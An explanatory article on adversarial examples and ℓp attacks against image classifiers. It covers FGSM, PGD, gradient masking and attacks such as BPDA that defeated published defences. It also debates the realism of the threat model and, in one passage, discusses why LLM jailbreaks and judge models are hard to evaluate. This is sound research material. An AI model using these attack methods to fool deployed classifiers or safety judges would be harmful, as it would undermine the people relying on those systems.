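# Robustness of image classifiers to ℓp attacks: why it is studied, how far it has come and where defences fall short

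## What are adversarial examples and ℓp attacks?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the right answer has stayed the same. The best-studied kind is a photograph with a faint pattern added to it. A person still sees the same object, but the model labels it as something else, such as an ostrich. An ℓp attack (pronounced "ell-p") is a method of finding such a pattern while keeping its size, measured by a mathematical norm, under a fixed limit. A classifier is robust to the extent that its answers stay correct under these attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) cited a count of more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples.

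An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. The classifier is a function f that takes this list, x, and returns a score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. A neural network's scores depend on a large set of weights, which training adjusts to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the correct class scores low relative to the others. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the trained network labels correctly.

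Research in this field often uses three image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, including 60,000 for training. CIFAR-10 contains the 3,072-number colour images just described, in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks (CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes). ImageNet, in its usual form, contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes and is by far the hardest of the three.

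### What Szegedy and colleagues found

Work on inputs designed to make learned models err is older than modern neural networks; *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists papers from 2004 onwards. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) drew attention to image classifiers by showing that a network can label an image correctly but mislabel a nearly identical one. Most people had assumed that the network would label both correctly, since a tiny change to a picture does not normally change what it shows.

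They took an image x, picked a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change r, in Euclidean length, such that the network gives x + r that label and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for the wrong label. They searched over the weighting for a small r that still made the network give the wrong label.

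The attack worked on every sample they tried, for all the networks they studied. On AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, they altered randomly chosen, correctly labelled images so that the network classified all of them as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an image file.

Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, a person could hardly read them, but the network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

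To check whether the examples merely exploited a quirk of one particular network, the researchers split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained networks on each, and tested the examples made for one network on the others. With the perturbations at their original size, examples made for one network fooled a network trained on the other half only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When the perturbations were scaled up by roughly half, to a distortion of 0.1, the rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. So at least part of the weakness comes from something that separately trained networks have in common.

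### Norms, balls and budgets

Calling a change "small" requires a way to measure it. Let δ be the list of differences between the altered image and the original, with one number per pixel value. The ℓp norm of δ raises the absolute value of each difference to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. Four of these norms matter here, and two changes to a CIFAR-10 image show how much their values can differ.

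| Norm | What it measures | Every value moved by 8/255 | One value moved from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of values changed | 3,072 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 96.4 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 1.74 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any one value | 0.031 | 1 |

ℓ0 is not strictly a norm but is usually treated as one, and ℓ∞ is the limit of the formula as p grows. The faint change across the whole picture is about thirty times smaller than the single altered value under ℓ∞, but it is larger under ℓ2 and nearly a hundred times larger under ℓ1. An attack that one norm rules out can therefore be allowed under another.

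The ℓp ball around an image is the set of all inputs within ℓp distance ε of it, where ε is the perturbation budget. The ℓ∞ ball is a box, so each pixel value can change by up to ε independently of the others. The ℓ2 ball is round and limits the total size of the change, so a large change to one pixel value leaves less room to change the rest.

The usual budgets are set by convention. The RobustBench leaderboard, introduced by Croce and colleagues, fixes ε at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for both CIFAR datasets, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. These budgets are meant to be small enough that no change within the ball alters the true label. The budget can be much larger for MNIST. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used 0.25 in ℓ∞,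 because each pixel of a digit amounts to "ink" or "no ink" and people can still read the digit after changes of that size.

### The attacker and the score

Defining an attack requires more than a budget. Carlini and colleagues ask that every defence come with a stated threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack, as in the ostrich example). In an ℓp attack, the attacker can set pixel values directly and choose any point in the ball.

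Researchers usually assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send in images and look at the answers, or train a substitute model. The white-box assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. White-box attacks are also the more informative test, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will withstand one with less.

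Robust accuracy can now be defined. It is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly at every point of the ball. One bad point anywhere in the ball and the image counts as a failure. The matching quantity in terms of loss is the robust risk, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the subject:

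robust risk = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximum is the largest loss L that any change within the budget can cause for an image x with true label y. The expectation E averages this worst-case loss over images and labels drawn from the data. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the robust risk is one minus the robust accuracy.

Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the ball contains the unaltered image. Stability alone does not guarantee high robust accuracy. For example, a classifier that answers "frog" to everything never changes its prediction under attack, but its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%, because a tenth of the test images are frogs.

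Nobody can test every point of a ball in 3,072 dimensions. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. An attack instead searches the ball for a point that the classifier gets wrong. If it finds one, the classifier is certainly not robust on that image, but if it finds none, either there are none or the search missed them. Attacks, including AutoAttack, the set of four that RobustBench runs, therefore give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the true value may well be lower.

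A second way to measure robustness does not use a fixed budget. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines a classifier's robustness as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its prediction, averaged over images. For most networks this distance is as hard to compute as robust accuracy, but both are easy to compute for one kind of classifier.

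### The linear case

Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by computing a single score, w·x + b. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. A positive score means the first class, and a negative score means the second. If an image belongs to the first class and has a positive score, the attacker wants to push that score below zero.

Adding δ to the image changes the score by w·δ, the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker can treat each pixel value separately. Where the weight is positive, lower the value by ε; where it is negative, raise it by ε. Each pixel value then takes ε|wᵢ| off the score, and together they take off

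ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights. No other change in the box does better, since every value has already moved as far as it may in the harmful direction.

An ℓ2 attack limits the total length of the perturbation to ε. The attacker lowers the score most by moving the input directly against w, changing each value in proportion to its weight. The score then falls by ε‖w‖₂, the largest drop the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality allows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the general rule that an ℓp attacker can shift the score by up to ε times the ℓq norm of w, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

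Now some numbers. Take a classifier for CIFAR-sized images whose 3,072 weights all have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. The ℓ1 norm of w is 3,072 × 0.01 = 30.72, and the ℓ2 norm is 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.554. With the usual budgets,

- an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 8/255 shifts the score by 30.72 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96;
- an ℓ2 attacker with ε = 0.5 shifts it by 0.554 × 0.5 ≈ 0.28.

If an image has a score of 0.8, the first attacker can lower it to about −0.16, which flips the label, but the second can lower it only to about 0.52. Both searches are exact here, so no change of ℓ2 length 0.5 or less can flip this image's label. (These calculations ignore the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1, which can only make the attacker's task harder.) Dividing the score by the same norms gives the size of the smallest change that flips the label, which is about 6.6/255 in ℓ∞ and about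 1.44 in ℓ2.

Random noise of the same size changes the score much less. If each pixel value moves up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, most of the 3,072 small effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by only about 0.017. The attacker moves each value by the same amount but chooses the signs so that the effects add up, which shifts the score by 0.96, about 55 (√3,072) times as much. Fawzi and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for linear classifiers: the distance an image can move before its label changes is larger in a random direction than in the worst direction, by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of inputs. This fits the MNIST experiment, where very noisy digits often kept their labels but barely altered ones did not.

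Goodfellow and colleagues concluded more broadly that high input dimension makes classifiers vulnerable. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, the ℓ∞ attacker can shift its score by εmn. This shift grows in proportion to n, provided the weights do not shrink as inputs are added, while no pixel value changes by more than ε. They tested a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits attacked at ε = 0.25.

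### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network is not linear, but over a short enough distance almost any smooth function looks like a straight line. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, a list that records, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. For a small change δ, the loss goes up by roughly g·δ. This is the linear problem again, with g in place of the weights, and an ℓ∞ attacker who wants the largest increase already knows the answer:

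x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. It needs only one gradient, which the backpropagation algorithm used for training can compute with little computation, whereas the 2013 search had to run an optimiser for each image.

This crude attack caused a maxout network (a type of neural network then in use) to misclassify 89.4% of the attacked MNIST digits at ε = 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1, though this ε applies to rescaled pixel values and is not directly comparable with 8/255. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, changed its label for one example image at ε = 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

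Goodfellow and colleagues took this success as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. That explanation is still disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the networks it measured were less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which counts against it. The attack doesn't depend on the explanation being right, but it does need its linear estimate of the loss to hold out to the edge of the ball. Where the loss curves before then, a single long step can miss adversarial examples. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues present as the multi-step version of the same attack, takes many shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

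## Why study ℓp attacks when real attackers are not limited to them?

The attacker in an ℓp threat model has white-box access and direct control of the pixel values, but must stay inside a small ℓp ball. Few people who want to fool a working system are in that position. Mangal, Leino and colleagues defend research on the problem in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), but they acknowledge the complaint that its threat model is both too weak and too strong, because real attackers have no reason to keep within a norm and seldom control the exact numbers that reach the classifier. Carlini and colleagues, who also think the problem is worth working on, call the threat model "highly limited". Both groups defend the work mainly on logical grounds, and neither claims that ℓp attacks resemble what criminals do.

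### A necessary condition and its premise

Let x be a photograph of a frog, and let S be the set of all altered versions of x that still show a frog to people. S is huge and includes x rotated, cropped, dimmed or with a hat drawn on the frog, as well as x with faint noise. A fully robust classifier labels every image in S as a frog. Let B be the ℓp ball around x. If every image in B still shows a frog to people, then B lies inside S, so a classifier that errs on any image in B is not fully robust.

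The same reasoning applies to each image in a test set, so the share of images that a classifier gets right throughout S cannot exceed its robust accuracy. For example, a classifier with a robust accuracy of 70% under ℓ∞ attack gets at most 70% of the images right throughout S. Attacks can overestimate robust accuracy but not underestimate it, so the accuracy measured under attack is also an upper bound on this share.

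This is why researchers call ℓp robustness necessary but not sufficient. A classifier with a perfect score in B may still fail if the picture is rotated. Carlini and colleagues write that ℓp robustness does not imply robustness under more realistic threat models, but that a classifier without it is "almost certainly" not robust under those models either.

The argument holds only if every image in the ball around a natural image has the same true label as that image. Carlini and colleagues state this as an assumption behind the usual definition of an adversarial example. Mangal and colleagues make it a condition of their theorem that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy against any attacker who stays within the ball. The theorem also requires any two natural images with different true labels to be at least 2ε apart. Researchers can measure these distances in a dataset, and Mangal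 and colleagues cite work that found the classes far enough apart. Checking that the label stays the same is harder, because the altered images are not in any dataset and only people can judge what they show.

ℓp tests assume that every picture in the ball around an image still shows the original class to people. If a ball contains a picture that doesn't (an invalid adversarial image), a classifier that followed human judgement would change its answer there, and the ℓp score would count that change as a mistake. If 5 test images in 100 had such a picture in their balls, a classifier that always agreed with people would score 95%, and one that scored 100% would have to disagree with people somewhere in those five balls. A smaller budget makes the assumption more likely to hold, but it also makes the test easier.

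Even if the premise is true, the conclusion concerns agreement with people rather than security. An attacker who sticks a printed patch on a road sign cannot reach most of the points in B, because the camera, the distance and the light all change the pixel values. A classifier might therefore have adversarial examples in B that no real attacker could deliver. Mangal and colleagues call resistance to ℓp attacks a minimal requirement for using models safely where security is critical. Requiring it is a sensible precaution, but the set argument does not prove that it is necessary for safe use.

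### What exact rules make possible

The ℓp ball is also an easily defined limit on the attacker. Without any limit, an attacker could replace the frog with a truck, and no defence could withstand that. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, a claim to have defended a classifier is often either impossible or trivial to refute. If two research groups use the same norm, budget and test set, they measure the same quantity, and a single adversarial example within the budget settles whether a classifier is robust on a given image.

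Exact rules also permit proofs. A program can reason about all the points in a ball because a formula describes them, but nobody has a formula for S. Mangal and colleagues consider using a second neural network to decide whether two images mean the same thing. They reject this as a basis for proof because an attacker might fool both networks at once, so a certificate would be only as reliable as the second network.

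Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that certification is futile even for ℓp balls. If a classifier gives two inputs different labels, the label must change somewhere on the straight line between them, and at that point an arbitrarily small step changes it. So no classifier that uses more than one label is robust at every possible input. This is correct, but for photographs the switching point may well be a blend of two pictures with no clear right answer, and robust accuracy is measured only on balls around images drawn from the data. Izza and Marques-Silva reply that a data distribution makes strange inputs unlikely without ruling them out. That limits what we can infer about future inputs from a certified score, as from any other test score, but the proof for a particular ball still holds.

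Carlini and colleagues list three common reasons for evaluating robustness, only one of which is to defend against real attackers. Another is to learn how a system behaves in the worst case. If one system fails on one input in a billion and another never fails, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the difference, but someone who deliberately searches for the failure may find it. If a capable attacker cannot make a system misbehave, it is unlikely to misbehave by chance. For ℓp attacks, this reassurance covers only disturbances inside the ball, such as slight sensor noise, and not fog or a leaf on the lens.

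The remaining reason is to compare machines with people. On some tasks networks label ordinary images about as well as people do, yet an attacker can often reduce their accuracy to the level of guessing with changes that would hardly affect a person. Carlini and colleagues note that humans with very little time to look also seem vulnerable to some adversarial examples. Mangal and colleagues illustrate why the comparison matters with an imaginary classifier that calls a cat a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. Tennis balls appear with dogs in the training data, but no person would use one to tell a dog from a cat. An adversarial perturbation means even less to a person than the ball does, yet it still changes the label, so the network must be relying on something that people do not use.

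Complaints about realism weaken this last argument the least, since it would hold even if there were no attackers. On this view, ℓp attacks are a way to diagnose a fault. Removing the fault inside the ℓp ball may not remove it elsewhere.

### Who needs a change that nobody can see?

Many papers on defences do appeal to security, and Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, took them at their word. They looked for a real product, service or system whose attacker would need a change that no person could detect. One of them was Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to introduce the fast gradient sign method four years before. They sorted attackers by what each is free to supply:

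| What the attacker may supply | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that people cannot detect | None found |
| A given input with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Any input that looks ordinary to people | Wearing a disguise past guards and a face-recognition camera |
| Any input that carries a required content | Spam, or malware that still works |
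| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The ℓp problem is closest to the top row, which is the only row without an example. People who watch a pirated boxing match will put up with odd cropping or a thick border, so the pirate can make large, obvious changes. A spammer has no original image to stay close to and can design one from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle attack is sometimes better for the attacker, who may escape notice for longer or be able to deny the attack. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one.

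They also examined stories that defence papers commonly told. In one, an attacker makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars will crash. That takes expertise and may not work on the deployed system, whereas anyone can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. Cars must cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some down. In another, a driver alters a licence plate to defeat traffic cameras. People can review those photographs, so the driver would do better with a spray that overexposes any picture of the plate.

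In the simplest attack they describe, the "test set attack", the attacker submits unmodified images and waits for one that the classifier gets wrong. A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this easier. Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much weight to give such errors, and the paper prints his view separately. He argues that security depends on whether an attacker can easily find an error and repeat it, as well as on how common errors are. FGSM, for example, tries a single point in the ball, a vanishing fraction of its volume, but on most undefended models that point is very likely to be an error. He would choose between models by estimating how often attackers will be present.

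That estimate can be made explicit. Suppose a defence costs a percentage points of clean accuracy and gains r points of robust accuracy, and that a share p of all inputs comes from ℓp attackers. If all errors are equally bad, the defended model makes fewer of them when

p > a / (a + r)

If a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by 10 points and raises it on attacked inputs by 50, it improves overall accuracy only when attackers supply more than a sixth of the inputs. In a comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, the threshold for preferring one defended model to an undefended one was 7.1%. Even that seems a high share for many image classifiers, though a content filter on a social network might well receive that many attacks.

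Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the best MNIST defence of the time, the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of 0.3. They altered the background pixels but left each digit and a narrow margin around it untouched. The digits remained perfectly legible, but the network's accuracy was 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which requires no access to the weights, took a median of six tries to cause an error. These changes are very large in every ℓp norm. A ball big enough to contain them would also contain images of other digits, so enlarging ε would not solve the problem. The results are compatible with the claim that ℓp robustness is necessary, but they show that a network with ℓp robustness may have little protection against other kinds of change.

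### What attackers do instead

While Gilmer and colleagues reasoned about what attackers would want, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradient computations. A security company then gave them data from its phishing detector, a deep-learning system that examines websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. They examined a small subset of the rest and found simple tricks that fraudsters have used for decades.

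Their other cases concern the effort an attack takes and the attacker's access to the system. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, some of which use no machine learning, and the early ones block attacks that depend on sending many queries. An attacker has to get past all four and may receive no immediate answer to learn from. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on an algorithm. Researchers often measure an attack's effort by the number of queries, which leaves out the attacker's time.

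A lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that attackers don't use adversarial examples, however. An incident database contains only what people noticed and reported, and a successful adversarial example may look like an ordinary error. On their poster, Apruzzese and colleagues allow that maybe real attackers do compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)", and they call for forensic methods to find out. Their case studies also come from phishing and spam rather than from photographs. Mangal and colleagues point to spectacles and T-shirts that fool face recognition, and to patches that make a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit. Those are researchers' demonstrations, so they show that such attacks are possible, not that criminals use them.

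Later work on other kinds of classifier makes the same complaint. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against systems that detect intruders in computer networks, because outsiders cannot see or query the model and cannot vary the features of network traffic independently. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker without gradients who tries changes at random and keeps the best.

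Robust accuracy does not depend on how an attacker looks for errors. If the ball contains none, random search will fail just as gradient-based search does. Researchers use gradients because they find errors quickly, and the resulting measurements are valid even though real attackers do not compute gradients. But real attackers also do not stay inside the ball, and that is a fair objection, at least to anyone who offers ℓp robustness as protection.

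### How much should one simplified problem count?

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) argues that simplified problems help drive progress, but that researchers should avoid focusing too heavily on any one of them. Malware does not need to resemble harmless software as long as it evades the detector, and someone trying to get a picture past a copyright filter can rotate it. The paper recommends work on visible attacks, attacks that the defender does not know in advance, and attackers with limited access to the model. Nicholas Carlini also co-wrote the 2019 defence of ℓp research, which is consistent with this advice because a problem can be worth solving and still take up too much of a field's attention.

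Goodfellow and his colleagues proposed ℓp attacks as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, hoping that its solution would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues judged in 2018 that this had not happened. The best methods trained directly on the ℓp measure, and their gains did not seem to extend to other kinds of change. Gilmer and colleagues suggested that researchers present such work as a contribution to machine learning instead of security. In a footnote, Goodfellow defended small-perturbation research as basic science that may have implications for security later.

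Mangal and colleagues reply that more of the work on ℓp robustness has carried over to other problems than the critics allow. They cite later findings that training for ℓp robustness also improved robustness to other changes, and that ℓp robustness is linked to easier transfer to new tasks and to predictions that people can interpret better. They add that the methods also apply to other changes. One number, the angle, describes each rotated version of an image, and an interval of angles is a one-dimensional ball, even though the rotated images themselves do not form an ℓp ball. Methods that bound a network's output over a ball of pixel values can then bound it over a range of angles. This only works for changes that a few numbers can describe, which leaves out most of S.

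Both sides therefore agree that the ℓp ball is a stand-in for S. They disagree about whether we can learn anything about the rest of S from success inside the ball, which only experiments can settle.

### A toy problem that remains unsolved

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that even the "toy" problem of ℓp robustness remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, although its goal, attacker and score are all clear. Much of the field has meanwhile turned to large language models, which generate text, and to jailbreaks, inputs that get such a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. Rando and colleagues argue that these new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

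Jailbreaks are harder to define formally than ℓp attacks. The correct label for an image depends on the image, so if an attacker turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, the classifier is right to answer "dog". Limiting the ℓp norm of the change serves to keep the cat recognisable as a cat. There is no such natural limit on what the attacker may write in a jailbreak, because the model should never give the harmful answer, whatever the input. "Harmful" also has no formal definition.

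The problem is harder to solve for language models because text comes in discrete units. An attacker can adjust a pixel value along a gradient but cannot adjust a word in the same way, and Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks on language models than automated methods do. Researchers who want to test a defence therefore have no reliable way to search for the strongest attack against it. Evaluation is also harder because researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and an attacker may be able to fool that model too. Companies also change their models without notice, so a result may be impossible to repeat.

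Rando and colleagues conclude from this that if researchers cannot make progress on carefully defined problems, there is little hope for vaguer ones. This is an argument from experience, not a proof, since the jailbreak problem does not contain the image problem in the way that S contains B. They discuss several objections. A language model's task might be easier, because it only has to withhold certain answers in every context, whereas a classifier must recognise guacamole and also never label a cat as guacamole. They answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. Companies can also surround a model with filters and monitoring, which lowers the risk to users but makes the system harder for outsiders to test. Newer models also seem harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be progress in the average case but see hardly any in the worst case,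 which is what ℓp research measures. For scientific work, they recommend new problems with limits as exact as those of the ℓp ball.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached similar conclusions in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, but they put more of the blame for slow progress on researchers. In their account, the field pursued better benchmark numbers and neglected rigorous testing, even where the rules were clear. Later evaluations showed that most of the improvised defences were flawed, often by using standard attacks that already existed when the defences appeared.

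## How is robustness measured, and why have so many defences failed?

Researchers estimate robust accuracy by attacking a classifier, so the estimate depends on the attack as well as the classifier. Researchers have repeatedly proposed a defence, tested it with an attack that happened not to work on it, and reported that the defence was robust. Other researchers then found an attack that worked.

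### Projected gradient descent

Most of these measurements start from PGD, the many-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used to train and test their networks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe it as follows. The attacker picks a random starting point x₀ in the ball B around the image and then repeats one update:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj_B(xᵢ + α · g)

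Here α is the step size, and g is the direction in which a step of length 1 raises the loss fastest, judging by the gradient at the current point xᵢ. "Length" means length in the norm of the attack. Under ℓ∞, g is the sign of the gradient, so every pixel value moves by α, as in a small FGSM step. Under ℓ2, g is the gradient divided by its own Euclidean length. (Despite the word "descent", the attack climbs the loss.)

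If a step leaves the ball, the projection Proj_B moves the point to the nearest point in the ball. For ℓ∞, it clips the change in each pixel value to between −ε and ε. For ℓ2, it scales down the whole change until its length is ε.

With a budget of 8, a pixel value of 100 on the 0–255 scale may move anywhere from 92 to 108. Suppose the step size is 2, the random start puts the value at 105 and the gradient is positive. The first step takes it to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection clips to 108. By then the other 3,071 values have moved too, so the gradient for this one may have turned negative, in which case the next step takes it back to 106. FGSM would have moved the value straight to 108 and left it there.

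The random start matters because the loss usually has many local peaks, and the peak that PGD reaches depends on where it begins. Tramèr and colleagues note that attacking each image several times from different starts can raise the success rate by 10% or more.

### Why a failed attack proves little

When PGD finds no misclassified point, it has checked perhaps a few hundred points and followed the gradient to one local maximum of the loss. A higher maximum may exist elsewhere, so the share of images still classified correctly after the attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

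Several attacks together give a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than any of them alone, provided that researchers count an image as a failure if any of the attacks succeeds on it. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and each of two attacks fools it on 30 of those. Each attack alone shows that robust accuracy is at most 60%. If the second attack succeeds on 10 images that the first missed, the two together fool the classifier on 40 images, so its robust accuracy is at most 50%.

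One defence that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested shows how far the bound can fall. It combined several networks and trained them to disagree about the wrong classes, in the hope that one perturbation would not fool them all. The original paper reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. Its PGD attack took only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel starting at its original value could reach the edge of the ball only if all ten steps went the same way.

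Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack without changing the defence. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, and with 250 steps to 10%, after which more steps made no difference. Making three attempts per image reduced it to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves back towards the original along the boundary between right and wrong answers. This attack reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times reduced it to 0%.

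The stop at 10% is worrying because the attack had converged, which is normally a reassuring sign, yet the estimate was still ten percentage points too high.

### Gradient masking

PGD follows the gradient, so it fails on a classifier whose gradient carries no useful information. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of an undefended network whose output scores are rounded very finely. The rounding hardly changes the labels, so nearly all the adversarial examples remain, but the scores become flat almost everywhere. Their gradient there is zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. An attacker can still find the adversarial examples by computing the slope from the difference in scores between two nearby points.

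This is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause it, and a remedy for each.

A defence shatters the gradient if it includes a step that has no usable derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged. An attacker can get around this by running the real defence to compute the output, but substituting a similar, smooth function to compute the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, but they are accurate enough for an attack that takes many steps.

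Some defences make random choices each time they classify an image, such as how to resize it. A gradient computed for one choice may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random choices, a technique called Expectation over Transformation.

Other defences run a long loop of computation before they classify. Differentiating through the loop is like differentiating through an extremely deep network, and the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow extremely large. The attacker can sometimes avoid the loop by rewriting the problem in terms of other variables, or use BPDA to replace the loop with something simpler.

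### The ICLR 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues then examined the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They attacked all nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, each under the threat model specified in its paper. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially.

For four of them, the accuracy under the original authors' attacks can be set beside the accuracy under the new ones:

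| Defence | Dataset | Original attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Altering and rebuilding the image (strongest versions) | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The budget is 0.031 in ℓ∞, or about 8/255, except in the third row, which uses ℓ2. Another defence, which switched off parts of the network at random, fell to 0% accuracy. Its original evaluation used a single gradient step, computed for a single random draw. The paper that proposed random resizing dismissed an attack that took more of the randomness into account as "computationally impossible".

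Three of the defences tried to clean the image before classifying it. This approach, often called purification, is attractive because it does not require changing the classifier. One method dropped random pixels and filled them in again, or rebuilt the picture from patches of clean images. PixelDefend used a generative model, which learns what ordinary images look like, to find a more probable image close to the input. Since a purifier is supposed to return nearly the same picture, the attacker can compute the gradient as though the picture had not changed. This simple version of BPDA defeated PixelDefend.

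The new attacks only partially defeated the third purifier, Defense-GAN, which replaces the input with the closest image that a generative model can produce. Athalye and colleagues tested it on MNIST and found adversarial examples among the images that the model can produce. A perfect purifier would return these unchanged, so it would not protect against them. The real purifier's errors sometimes disrupt an attack by accident, and the best attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

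The seventh method looked for signs that an image was adversarial. It wasn't meant as a defence, although the paper introducing it had argued that it was hard to evade. The attackers reduced accuracy to 5% simply by making high-confidence adversarial examples for the original classifier and ignoring the detector.

Both defences that held up were forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy at the 0.031 budget. The other kept 15% at about half that budget, close to the claimed 16%.

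### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list signs that a defence is masking its gradients:

- a one-step attack does better than a many-step attack;
- an attack without access to the model does better than a white-box attack;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none;
- a larger budget does not make the attack more successful;
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.

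Each describes a result that would be impossible if the attack were working properly. A white-box attacker, for instance, can do anything that a black-box attacker can. Yet in the original paper on thermometer encoding with adversarial training, accuracy was 80% under the white-box attack and 67% on adversarial examples copied from a different network, which was evidence that the paper's headline figure was too high.

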